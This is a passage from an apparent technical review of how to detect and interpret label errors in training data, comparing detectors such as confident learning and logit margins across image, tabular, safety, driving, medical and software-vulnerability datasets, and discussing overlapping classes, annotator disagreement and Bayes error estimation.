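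| EKFAC | Gradients, adjusted with an approximate Hessian | 0.609 | 0.334 |

EKFAC, which uses an approximate Hessian, scored lowest of these five in both versions. Two methods left out of the table, DataInf and plain dot products of gradients, scored lower still. EKFAC also took the longest of the gradient methods, at 12 hours on one GPU, compared with 2.5 for LESS and 1.25 for gradient similarity.

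All the attribution methods lost accuracy when refusals were present. A harmful request followed by a refusal resembles the same kind of request followed by a harmful answer, just as "no gas detected" resembles "gas detected". The methods flagged many refusals as unsafe, and deleting them would remove examples that teach the model to refuse.

In the easier version, Jiao and colleagues also retrained three language models after removing the 30 most suspect examples found by each of four methods. Models trained on data filtered with LESS gave the fewest fully harmful answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset, even though WildGuard was usually better at detecting unsafe examples. An influence-based method may find the examples that matter most to a particular model. But the differences were partly noise, since in one of the nine combinations all four models trained on filtered data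 gave more harmful answers than the model trained on the unfiltered data.

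## How many label errors do these methods find, and how many do they miss?

The tests described so far used different datasets, kinds of error and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Pickler and colleagues tested the main detectors in the same way across 17 settings, ten with photographs and seven with tables of measurements. They changed labels at random in 13 settings, and the other four had real errors. Each detector could flag as many labels for review as there were errors, so if 20% of the labels were wrong, it could flag the 20% it ranked as most suspect. The researchers then measured the share of errors left after the review.

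The number of flags equals the number of errors, so for every missed error, a correct label was flagged. If 10% of the errors remain, 10% of the flags were false alarms. The test favors detectors because it assumes that the team knows how many errors there are and that reviewers correct every flagged error.

### Results of the benchmark

The average-probability logit margin was the best score overall. It averages a model's predictions over training, then compares the recorded label with the highest-scoring other label. The table compares it with four versions of confident learning, all using out-of-sample predictions. CIFAR-10N gives each CIFAR-10 photograph three new labels from crowdworkers. Its "aggregate" version uses the majority label, and its "worse" version uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three is wrong. Clothing1M and Food-101N contain web photographs labelled from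 online text and search terms.

| Data | Labels wrong | Left by average-probability margin | Left by simple rule | Left by count matrix | Left by pruning by class | Left by pruning by noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random flips to one neighbouring class | 20% | 6.1% | 33.1% | 23.1% | 33.1% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random flips to any class | 20% | 7.2% | 9.3% | 23.8% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
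| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 9% | 23.4% | 29.5% | 52.5% | 37.4% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, worse | 40% | 12.6% | 16.9% | 27.8% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 28.4% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 38.4% | 38.3% |
| Food-101N | 19% | 35.1% | 44.5% | 66.3% | 44.7% | 60.1% |
| Cardiotocography, random flips | 20% | 30.6% | 40.7% | 41.0% | 40.7% | 44.2% |

The margin score missed fewer errors than every version of confident learning in all seven rows. Fixing the number of flags puts confident learning at a disadvantage, because the method normally sets that number itself. Pickler and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on the photographs, in which the margin score flagged exactly as many labels as the count matrix or one of the pruning rules did. The margin score still missed fewer errors every time. On Food-101N, for example, pruning by class missed 33.6% and the margin score missed 23.9%.

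Out-of-sample predictions from cross-validation helped less than one would expect from the theory of confident learning. Pickler and colleagues tested the logit margin, averaged over training, on a version of CIFAR-10 with some labels flipped to a neighbouring class. Ordinary training left 8.3% of the errors undetected, and cross-validation left 18.7%. They suggest that each model in cross-validation is weaker because it trains on less data, and that scores from separate models may not be comparable. When the model had memorised many wrong labels, cross-validation did improve some scores that use only one epoch.

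Random errors can also be hard to find. The cardiotocography data set has 1,700 training records of unborn babies' heartbeats, each with 21 measurements. Flipping a fifth of the labels created about 340 errors, and the margin score missed about 104 of them, or 31%. The network had memorised many of the wrong labels. A method that groups records by how their losses change during training missed only 20.9%, but it did worse than the margin score on most of the photographs. The best score for photographs may therefore not be the best for a small table of sensor readings.

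### Why human errors are harder to find

Randomly flipped labels usually belong to clear examples. Suppose a photograph plainly shows a cat, but a flip has changed its label to "ship". A model might give "cat" a probability of 0.95 and "ship" 0.01. The margin is then ln(0.95/0.01), or 4.6, which puts the label near the top of the list.

People are more likely to mislabel unclear pictures, where the model is also unsure. If someone labels a blurred cat as a dog, the model might give "cat" 0.50 and "dog" 0.45, a logit margin of 0.1. For a correctly labelled dog that looks like a cat, it might give "dog" 0.40 and "cat" 0.55, a margin of 0.3. The detector would then rank the correct label as more suspect than the mistake.

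CIFAR-10N allows a fairly direct comparison between human errors and random flips, because the photographs and the network are the same in both tests. With 40% human errors, the margin score missed 12.6% of them. With 50% random errors, it missed 5.7%. The aggregate labels, which are set by majority vote, contain far fewer errors, but the score missed 23.4% of them. One reason is that errors are harder to find when they are rare. Picking labels at random would miss 91% of the errors in the aggregate labels and 60% in the labels with 40% human errors. Another likely reason is that a majority vote removes isolated slips but keeps the mistakes that several people made on the same picture.

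Label errors are also harder to detect when the same mistake is repeated, because the model learns it. In one of Clothing1M's 14 classes, 149 labels were correct and 1,185 were wrong, and most detectors did no better than chance on that class.

Better settings do not seem to solve this. Pickler and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings on a tenth of the training data, using information about which labels were correct. With the margin score, the share of errors left fell only from 23.3% to 22.3% on CIFAR-10N aggregate and did not improve on Food-101N.

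### Precision when 1% of labels are wrong

Most of the benchmark's datasets had far more errors than a carefully labelled safety dataset should have. Suppose 10,000 alarm records include 100 wrong labels, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones. It finds 80 errors but also flags 5% of 9,900, or 495, correct labels. Its precision is

80 ÷ (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

If 2,000 of the labels were wrong instead, the same detector would find 1,600 errors and raise 400 false alarms, for a precision of 80%.

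Whether 14% is good enough depends on whether a person reviews the flagged records or a program flips their labels. Reviewing all 575 would correct 80 errors, while reviewing 575 random records would correct about 6. But if a program flipped all 575 labels, it would fix 80 errors and create 495. The dataset would then have 515 wrong labels, about five times as many as before. With two classes, automatic flipping reduces errors only if the detector flags fewer than 80 of the 9,900 correct labels, or about 0.8%.

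### Data for training harmless language models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, audited 11 datasets for training harmless language models. The data came from public sources including comments rated for toxicity, conversations released by Anthropic, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. On average, their framework found and fixed errors in 6.16% of the labels, and models trained on the corrected labels performed better.

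The 6.16% average leaves out any errors the framework missed and includes any correct labels it mistook for errors. At that rate, a dataset of 100,000 conversations would have about 6,000 corrected labels. Even a small share of unsafe conversations labelled safe could teach a model to give harmful answers.

An audit can also produce a very high figure if it checks labels for something they were never meant to record. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to judge 43,452 pairs of answers from SafeRLHF. The model rated 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe. Each label marks the safer of two answers, and both can be unsafe, so 82.2% is not the share of labels that were wrong. The labels on those unsafe answers become errors only if a developer treats "preferred" as "safe".

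### Driving data

Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) looked for errors in the boxes that mark objects in photographs (*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*). They scored each possible error by the loss of an object detector, a model that finds and classifies objects, then inspected the 200 highest-scoring cases in each dataset. They counted any case they were unsure about as a false alarm.

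| Dataset | Cases with a real error, any type | Cases with a real error, missing boxes only |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (driving) | 15.5% | – |
| KITTI (driving) | 47.5% | – |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 24.5% | 61.0% |
| VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| A company's photographs of car parts | – | 97.0% |

Precision rose sharply on COCO and VOC when the researchers searched only for objects without a box. They had noticed that missing boxes were the most common type of error, although the general search had put almost none of these errors in its top 200. Knowing which errors are common in a dataset can therefore help as much as a better score. These figures measure only precision, since nobody knew how many errors the datasets contained.

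To count missed errors, somebody has to label the data again without relying on a detector. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) did this for pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. Crowdworkers first drew boxes around every person they could find. For each box, 11 people then judged whether it showed a real human and 11 judged what the person was doing, with extra answers collected where they disagreed. A check of 200 of the images suggested that the new labels missed about 0.5% of pedestrians.

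The original dataset had 896 pedestrian labels in these images. Under strict rules, which excluded small figures, doubtful cases and regions marked "Don't Care", the new labels revealed 206 errors. In 97 of these, a pedestrian had no label in the original dataset, and in 109 the box fitted badly. Without those exclusions, there were 862 errors. Penquitt and colleagues divide the number of errors by the sum of errors and original labels, which gives an error rate of 18% to 49%, depending on the rules.

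The two audits of KITTI had very different results. Among Schubert and colleagues' top 200 cases, 75 were boxes with no visible object, and none was an object missing its label. Many of the empty boxes came from video sequences in which an object kept its label while something, such as a bus, hid it for several frames. The audits covered different images and classes, but the contrast shows that an audit led by a detector can overlook missing labels, which are a common and dangerous kind of error.

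Penquitt and colleagues also measured how many label errors a detector could possibly find. A ranking method can flag an error, such as a missing pedestrian, only if the object detector proposes a box there. In a comparison that included the "Don't Care" regions, there were 330 missing or badly fitting boxes. Even at the lowest confidence threshold, one object detector proposed boxes for 186 of them and another for 260, so they missed 44% and 21%. With less strict rules about size, up to 66% went unnoticed.

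The study also tests the benchmark's assumption that review is perfect. The quickest review asked 11 people only whether the box contained a pedestrian, and took about 38 seconds of work per box. It introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues concluded that low-quality review added more errors than it removed. The most careful labels took about 125 seconds and an average of 48 answers per box.

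Checking a random sample is an easier way to estimate the error rate. *CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam videos, includes an audit of 225 segments drawn at random within groups defined by continent and time of day. The reviewer found one wrong vehicle label and no wrong time-of-day labels, though the 95% interval for the time-of-day error rate still extends to 1.7%.

The same limit applies to checking what a detector missed. In the example with 10,000 alarms, the detector leaves 9,425 records unflagged, 20 of them mislabeled. If a team checked 225 of the unflagged records at random and found no errors, the 95% interval would still allow for up to about 160 errors. A small random sample can therefore rule out a high error rate, but not a few dangerous mistakes.

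### Software flaws and chest X-rays

Detectors did much worse on real errors in security data. In Croft and colleagues' study of Firefox files, confident learning found only 11.3% of the vulnerabilities among files labelled clean, and only 4.1% of its flags were correct.

An average release had about 83 hidden vulnerabilities in 9,621 files. With confident learning, a team would check about 230 files to find 9 of them. Another method, which flagged files that resembled known vulnerable files more than the rest, found 55.5% with a precision of 2.9%, so a team would check about 1,600 files to find about 46. The true precision could be higher, because some apparent false alarms may be undiscovered vulnerabilities. Croft and colleagues suggest that confident learning did badly because vulnerable and clean files were not clearly separable.

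Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, found an even larger systematic error in a public collection of chest X-rays. Software had produced the labels from the doctors' written reports. Radiologists reviewed both the images and the reports for 2,160 studies and found an enlarged heart in 1,080, of which the labels had recorded only 14.

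The software had mostly read the reports correctly. In 94.8% of the 1,066 missed cases, the report did not mention the heart's size, and the researchers suggest that hospital doctors concentrated on the patient's immediate problem. The labels are therefore badly wrong about the images, even though they would be accurate as a record of what doctors wrote. Half of the matched sample had an enlarged heart, so these counts do not show how common the error is across the whole collection. Agreement was better for the two other conditions the researchers checked, though still far from perfect.

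Confident learning could not be expected to find these errors. With two classes, its proof requires each class to receive the wrong label less than half the time, but here 98.7% of the enlarged hearts were labelled as normal. A model that learned the labels perfectly would give such an image a 98.7% probability of being labelled normal, so the wrong label would have high self-confidence. Even with less extreme errors, *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that confident learning misses many mislabelled medical images.

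Labelling teams can create systematic errors too. In interviews for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), developers of driving systems said that annotators repeat the same mistakes when nobody regularly reviews their work and gives them feedback.

### Does moderate noise do much harm?

Missing some wrong labels would matter less if models tolerated them well. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested this with LeanGuard, a guard model with 395 million parameters trained on 127,465 conversations. Na flipped a share of the training labels at random and measured the average F1 score (0 to 100) on public tests.

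| Labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5, a smaller language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost an average of 0.81 points for each 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost 1.55. With 10% of its labels flipped, LeanGuard still matched a larger guard model trained on the original labels. Schubert and colleagues found a similar tolerance in object detectors. When they corrupted 20% of the training boxes in driving scenes, average precision, a standard accuracy measure for object detection, fell by at most 3.9 percentage points.

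There is a simple reason why random flips do so little harm. If the true probability of danger at some input is p, and every label has the same chance δ of being flipped, the share of "dangerous" labels becomes

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p + δ(1 − 2p)

If δ is below one half, this share is above one half exactly when p is. So the most probable class stays the same, although the model may need more data to learn it.

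This protection applies only when the model chooses the most probable class. In the medical example, missing a danger has a loss of 10 and passing a case to a person has a loss of 0.5, so passing a case on is better than calling it safe once the probability of danger exceeds 5%. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, even a plainly harmless input appears to have a 10% chance of being dangerous, so a model that learned these probabilities would pass every case to a person. The team would have to correct the probabilities for the noise or choose a new threshold.

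Guard models often need a strict threshold to avoid blocking harmless requests. In Na's test, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful inputs when limited to flagging 1% of harmless ones. Na reports this figure only for training without added label flips, so we can't tell from the small losses in F1 how label noise affects a guard model at that threshold.

Random flips are even less informative about systematic errors in a rare class. Suppose a guard model trains on 10,000 prompts, including 100 examples of one rare attack. If 1% of all labels flip at random, about one of the 100 attacks gets a wrong label and the model can still learn from the other 99. If reviewers do not recognise the attack and label all 100 examples safe, the overall error rate is also 1%, but the model learns to let the attack through.

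The F1 score would hardly reveal the problem. On a correctly labelled test with the same mix of prompts, a model that missed every example of the attack but made no other mistakes would catch 4,900 of the 5,000 harmful prompts and score 99.0. It would lose one point, about as much as LeanGuard lost with 10% random flips. If the same reviewers had labelled the test, the model would score 100.

Human labelling errors also seem to do more harm than the same number of random ones. Pickler and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with different label errors and tested it on clean labels. Its accuracy was 81.6% with 40% human errors and 81.8% with 50% random errors. It was 90.3% with 9% human errors and 90.0% with 20% of labels flipped to a neighbouring class.

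A small number of systematic errors may have had a large effect in the Firefox data. Croft and colleagues identified hidden vulnerabilities in less than 1% of the files, but adding them gave the model about five times as many vulnerable examples. The chance that it ranked a vulnerable file above a clean one rose from 70% to 89%. Part of this gain may have come from the model recognising files that stayed vulnerable from the training release to the test release. Removing the files that confident learning flagged instead raised the chance of a correct ranking only to 72%, and the share of vulnerabilities the model caught fell from 57.8% to 53.4%.

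## How can overlapping classes be told apart from wrong labels?

As the first section showed, the alarm block's 60/40 split could come from wrong labels on harmless alarms or from correct labels on overlapping classes. More records of the same kind would not show which, because even in a block of a million, the share of danger labels would still be about 40% in both cases.

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data allows only one value for it. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) shows that true classes are not identifiable from one noisy label per example without further assumptions. With two classes there are three unknowns: the true probability of danger (p), the chance that a safe alarm gets a danger label (a) and the chance that a dangerous alarm gets a safe label (b). Single labels provide only one number, the share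 of danger labels.

Reviewing each alarm several times provides more information. With three reviews, the team learns what share of alarms get zero, one, two or three votes for "dangerous". These four shares add up to 1, so they supply three independent numbers for the three unknowns. In general, Nguyen and colleagues find that C classes require at least 2C − 1 labels per example. The table gives the expected result for the 100 alarms in the block under three explanations. Under each one, 40% of all votes are for "dangerous".

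| Votes for "dangerous" | All alarms harmless, 40% of reviews wrong | 40 alarms dangerous, no reviews wrong | 20 alarms dangerous, 25% of reviews of harmless alarms wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 22 alarms | 60 alarms | 34 alarms |
| 1 of 3 | 43 | 0 | 34 |
| 2 of 3 | 29 | 0 | 11 |
| 3 of 3 | 6 | 40 | 21 |

This works only if the reviewers can examine the alarms themselves. If they see only the model's inputs, all 100 alarms look the same to them, so their votes cannot depend on which ones were dangerous. The reviewers must also make their mistakes independently. Even then, the first column would look the same if all the alarms were dangerous and reviewers missed 60% of them, so the team has to assume that reviewers are right more often than wrong about each class.

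Nguyen and colleagues avoid extra reviews by generating additional labels from each example's nearest neighbours. Like the neighbour votes described earlier, these labels would add no information in the alarm block.

### Assumptions that can replace extra reviews

If label noise depends only on the true class, a team can measure it elsewhere and correct for it in the block. Let s be the share of danger labels at some input. Rearranging the noise formula from the first section gives

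p = (s − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

Suppose 3% of alarms from scheduled tests, which are all harmless, have a danger label, and 5% of alarms from confirmed fires have a safe label. For the block, p is (0.4 − 0.03)/0.92, or about 0.40, so nearly all of the conflict comes from overlap. But the formula would give the same answer if every alarm in the block were harmless and reviewers had been unusually careless with this kind of alarm.

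The tests and fires are useful here because the team knows their true class. Other methods only assume that such pure inputs exist. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) studies noise that depends only on the class and gives two conditions under which the true classes can be identified. First, the share of wrong labels among the records labelled safe and the share among those labelled dangerous must add up to less than 1. Second, neither class may be a mixture that contains the other. This holds, for example, if each class has some inputs that never occur in the other.

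Whenever the two observed distributions differ, exactly one solution meets both conditions, and it is the one with the most label noise. The method therefore always gives an answer, and it attributes as much of the overlap to wrong labels as the data allow. If even the safest-looking alarms had a 3% chance of being dangerous, the method would wrongly count that 3% as labelling errors.

Pure examples can be hard to obtain. Blanchard and colleagues worked on detectors that distinguish neutrons from gamma rays for nuclear safeguards. The fission events that produce neutrons also produce gamma rays, so about half of the pulses recorded as neutrons may be gamma rays. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) also relies on pure examples of each class, and no one can confirm from noisy labels alone that such examples exist.

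Telling overlapping classes apart from wrong labels requires stronger assumptions when the label noise varies with the input. *MIND* (2026) assumes that there are a limited number of hidden error patterns, each with its own rates of confusing one class with another, and that each pattern affects some inputs that no other pattern does. One such pattern might capture mistakes made on night shifts, but only if something in the record indicates the shift.

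Using a trusted subset requires fewer assumptions. Suppose an expert can establish what happened in ten randomly chosen alarms from the block. If 40% of the block were dangerous, the chance that all ten would be harmless would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so ten checks can separate the two extreme explanations. Ten checks are too few to measure p precisely, because finding four dangerous alarms would leave a 95% interval from 12% to 74%. The approach fails if the expert knows no more than the original reviewers did, or if the checked records come from a different part of the data.

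### What repeated reviews indicate

If independent reviewers all reject a recorded label, it is probably wrong, unless they share a misleading guideline. If they agree with one another on each alarm but give different answers for alarms with identical inputs, the labels are probably right, and the reviewers may be using information missing from the model's inputs.

Disagreement about a single alarm is harder to interpret. Asking the same reviewers to label it again can help show whether they apply different standards or someone made a slip. "Cannot tell" answers suggest that the evidence is insufficient. Without that option, reviewers have to guess, and their guesses look like disagreement.

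How many reviews does it take to tell a clear alarm, where 5% of reviewers would dissent, from a contested one, where 40% would? A team can count the dissenting votes and call the alarm contested if they reach some threshold. With n independent reviews and a dissent rate d, the chance of exactly k dissenting votes is

(number of ways to choose k reviews from n) × dᵏ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

| Reviews | Dissenting votes needed to call an alarm contested | Clear alarms called contested | Contested alarms called clear |
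|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 14% | 22% |
| 5 | 2 | 2% | 34% |
| 9 | 2 | 7% | 7% |
| 14 | 3 | 3% | 4% |

Keeping both error rates below 5% takes at least 14 reviews per alarm. Three reviews per alarm can therefore help explain a block of 100 alarms but provide little information about any one of them. Reviewing all 1,000 alarms 14 times would take 14,000 reviews, so a team would normally review only the doubtful cases that many times.

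### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from legitimate variation by asking annotators to explain their labels. Four annotators read 500 pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis, and decided whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or does neither. The pairs came from a collection whose original annotators had often disagreed. Each annotator gave one or more labels per pair, with a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations.

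At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw all the explanations anonymously, including their own. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still approved of their own explanation.

In one example, the premise was that a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis was that preprints can cost as much as $5. An annotator first labeled the pair a contradiction because the price in the text was 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected that reasoning.

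The annotators approved 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 89%. If each label is counted once per pair, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, and each of the other 749 still had support from at least one annotator who had chosen it. After the researchers removed the explanations that annotators had rejected as their own mistakes, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mistakes therefore accounted for some of the disagreement, but the pairs still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each.

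This definition misses mistakes that annotators still believe are correct. It can also count a label as an error when other annotators accept it. In the newspaper example, two others accepted the contradiction label after the annotator who gave it had rejected it. Keeping only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators approved raised agreement to 0.69, but a majority can reject a valid minority view.

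Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well different rankings found the 129 errors.

| Ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| Confidence from data cartography | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4, which also saw the explanations | 31.3% | 46 |
| How many of 100 crowdworkers chose the label | 32.5% | 35 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8% | 42 |
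| Approvals from the other annotators | 46.5% | 47 |

Data cartography was only slightly better than chance, and most of its false alarms were valid labels on pairs that had more than one. It was more useful as a supplement to human votes, and ranking by the four annotators' votes with cartography confidence as the tie-breaker gave the best average precision, 50.4%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

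*From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalysed these judgements to see whether the annotators were measuring one shared truth. Disagreement would come from difficult items if acceptance of an explanation depended mainly on the sentence pair, but if it depended mainly on who wrote and who judged the explanation, the annotators probably had different but consistent interpretations. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between sentence pairs, 0.23 between pairings of writer and judge, and 0.02 between writers.

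The paper concludes that the data fit individual interpretations better than a single truth. The result looks more mixed, because differences between items were four times as large as differences between pairs of annotators, and there were only four annotators. The paper also warns that two people may agree consistently because they had the same training or use the same shortcut.

### Measuring ambiguity

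Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a score that includes a "can't solve" answer. It is the probability that one annotator finds the task unsolvable or, failing that, gives a different answer from a second annotator who finds it solvable. If q_k is the share of answers for class k and u is the share of "can't solve" answers, then

ambiguity = 1 − (sum of q_k² over the classes) ÷ (1 − u)

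The ambiguity score is 1 if every reviewer answers "can't solve". If reviewers split 60 to 40 on an alarm and nobody chooses "can't solve", the score is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.48. If a fifth of the reviewers choose "can't solve" and the rest still split 60 to 40, it rises to 0.58.

With two classes and no "can't solve" answers, the score cannot exceed 0.5. A modified version stretches the scale so that an even split scores 1, but it barely distinguishes the two examples above, which would score 0.96 and 0.97.

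The weight given to a "can't solve" answer is partly a matter of convention. If 80% of reviewers say "safe" and 20% say "can't solve", the 2025 score is 0.20. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier measure to find difficult images in driving data. That measure gives 0.60 for the same answers because it treats even a few "can't solve" answers as strong evidence of ambiguity. Teams should also keep the count of each answer, because a single score doesn't show the cause. A 2025 score of about 0.20 can equally come from an 89 to 11 split with no "can't solve" answers.

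The score is uncertain when there are only a few answers. Klugmann and Kondermann account for this with a Bayesian estimate, which starts with a prior distribution over the possible answer shares and updates it with each answer. If the prior treats all shares of "safe", "dangerous" and "can't solve" as equally likely, then after five unanimous "safe" answers, the chance that the next reviewer will agree is only 6/8, or 75%. After twenty, it is 91%. The calculation assumes that reviewers are interchangeable, which the VariErr data give some reason to doubt.

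### Estimating the Bayes error

One way to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate possible with the given inputs, uses a nearest-neighbour classifier that copies the label of the most similar known record. Let R be the Bayes error and N the error rate this classifier approaches as the data grow. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that

R ≤ N ≤ 2R(1 − R)

They required some conditions on the data, which Devroye (1981) removed in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*.

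Two records chosen at random from the alarm block have different labels with a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. The block makes up a tenth of the data and the other records involve no uncertainty, so N is 4.8%. The inequalities place the Bayes error between 2.5% and 4.8%. If all the labels are correct, the Bayes error is 4%, which is within that range. If all the alarms are harmless, the calculation still gives the same range, even though the Bayes error for the true classes is zero.

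Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use soft labels. They average the smaller of c and 1 − c over all records, where c is a record's probability of danger. The method requires neither a trained model nor the inputs, which helps when medical records are private.

In practice, c is usually the share of reviewers who chose a class, and the estimated Bayes error is too low when each example has few reviews. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of calling an alarm dangerous, the smaller share should be 0.40, but it averages 0.24 with three reviews and 0.30 with five, and is always zero with one. For the full set of alarms, three reviews would give an estimated Bayes error of 2.4% instead of 4%.

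Ushio and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks quickly where one class is clearly more likely and more slowly near an even split. They showed that it is at most 0.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels per image, when the images are divided into animals and non-animals. Ishida and colleagues can remove the bias entirely if the more likely class is known for each record, because they can then average the votes for the less likely class.

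Wrong labels usually push the estimate up. If each label has the same chance δ of flipping, the apparent Bayes error with two classes is

R + δ(1 − 2R)

If the true Bayes error is 4% and 10% of labels are flipped at random, the apparent Bayes error is 13.2%. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) tests estimators by adding known amounts of noise and checking whether the estimates rise as expected. An estimator can pass this test and still count the dataset's original labelling errors as overlap. Systematic errors can also lower the estimate. If reviewers marked the whole block as safe, including 40 dangerous alarms, the estimate would fall to zero.

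Calibration does not guarantee a correct estimate either. In an example from Ushio and colleagues, two equally common classes do not overlap. A model that assigns every input a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of the inputs belong to each class, but the estimated Bayes error is 50% instead of zero. They prove that isotonic calibration, which adjusts probabilities without changing their order, gives the right answer with enough data if the original soft labels rank the inputs correctly. The proof also requires one label per input drawn from the true class probabilities, so systematic labelling errors would still bias the estimate.

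### Uncertainty that more data can reduce

Epistemic uncertainty arises when a model has seen too few relevant examples. It shrinks with more data, unlike the aleatoric uncertainty that comes from overlap.

A single predicted probability does not distinguish overlapping classes from wrong labels. The alarm block has 40 danger labels among 100 records. If another kind of alarm had two among five, a model could reasonably predict a 40% chance of danger for both. But if we start by treating every probability as equally likely, the 95% interval is 31% to 50% for the block and 12% to 78% for the other kind. More records might move the second prediction close to 0 or 1, while the first would probably stay near 40%. The first prediction would also stay there if reviewers kept making the same mistakes, so a probability that stays the same as data is added does not prove that the classes overlap.

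Comparing several models can help. If five models trained on different samples all give an alarm a 50% chance of danger, the classes may overlap there. If some give 5% and others 95%, the average may still be 50%, but the models probably need more data. But this test is not reliable. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that disagreement between models is guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty.

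Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty measures on language models answering factual questions, some of which had several valid answers. For example, the most common rock in the Earth's crust is granite in the continents but mafic rock under the oceans. The measures predicted errors better on unambiguous questions, because a model could be uncertain about an ambiguous question without being wrong.

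The measures were also poor at recognising ambiguity. For Llama-3.1-8B, on a dataset built for this purpose, each measure ranked a random ambiguous question above a random unambiguous one only 54% or 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier using the model's internal activations reached 73%. Adding information about ambiguity improved the prediction of errors, even on a quiz dataset that was supposed to have one correct answer per question.

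## When do conflicting labels call for new input features rather than relabelling?

If reviewers relied on a fact that the model's input lacks, the team has to change the input rather than the labels. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with two classes of points and a single feature. The classes overlap in the middle of the feature's range, and more points of the same kind would not help a model separate them there. Adding a second feature removes the overlap. Aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more examples do not reduce, therefore depends on which features the input contains.

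*Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes omitted features from label errors, inaccurate feature values and values missing from only some records. Collecting more records of the same kind fixes none of these problems.

### Why a new feature cannot raise average uncertainty

Let Y be the label, X the existing inputs and Z a candidate feature. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the entropy of the label at each input, averaged over all inputs. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the alarm block's entropy is 0.97 bits, the same as the 0.67 given earlier in natural logarithms. For any candidate feature,

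H(Y | X, Z) ≤ H(Y | X)

Suppose Z divides the records at one input into subgroups. The probability of danger at that input is the weighted average of the subgroups' probabilities. Entropy plotted against probability forms an arch that rises from 0 at either end to 1 bit in the middle. The weighted average of points on an arch never lies above the arch, so the average entropy of the subgroups cannot exceed the entropy of the whole. The two entropies are equal only if Z provides no information about Y beyond what X provides.

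The Bayes error cannot rise either, but it may stay the same when the entropy falls. Suppose a feature splits the alarm block into two groups of 50, with 16 dangerous alarms in one and 24 in the other. The average entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.95 bits. "Safe" is still the more common label in both groups, so a classifier that picks that label still makes 40 errors.

### Adding pressure to the alarm block

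Suppose the reviewers could see a pressure gauge whose reading is missing from the alarm records. Adding it splits the block as follows:

| Group | Dangerous | Safe | Minimum errors | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole block, without pressure | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0.97 bits |
| High pressure | 38 | 2 | 2 | 0.29 bits |
| Low pressure | 2 | 58 | 2 | 0.21 bits |
| Whole block, with pressure | 40 | 60 | 4 | 0.24 bits |

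The last entropy is the weighted average 0.4 × 0.29 + 0.6 × 0.21. For the full set of 1,000 records, the minimum error rate falls from 4% to 0.4%. But the rough-set quality of classification (the share of records in groups with only one label) stays at 0.9 because both new groups still contain both labels, so a team using only this measure would think pressure was useless.

Relabelling the block by majority would improve the scores even more. It would turn all 40 danger labels into safe ones, which would bring the minimum errors and the entropy to zero and the quality to 1. These measures depend only on how consistent the recorded labels are with the inputs, so they improve when the danger labels are erased, and a team can't use them to choose a remedy.

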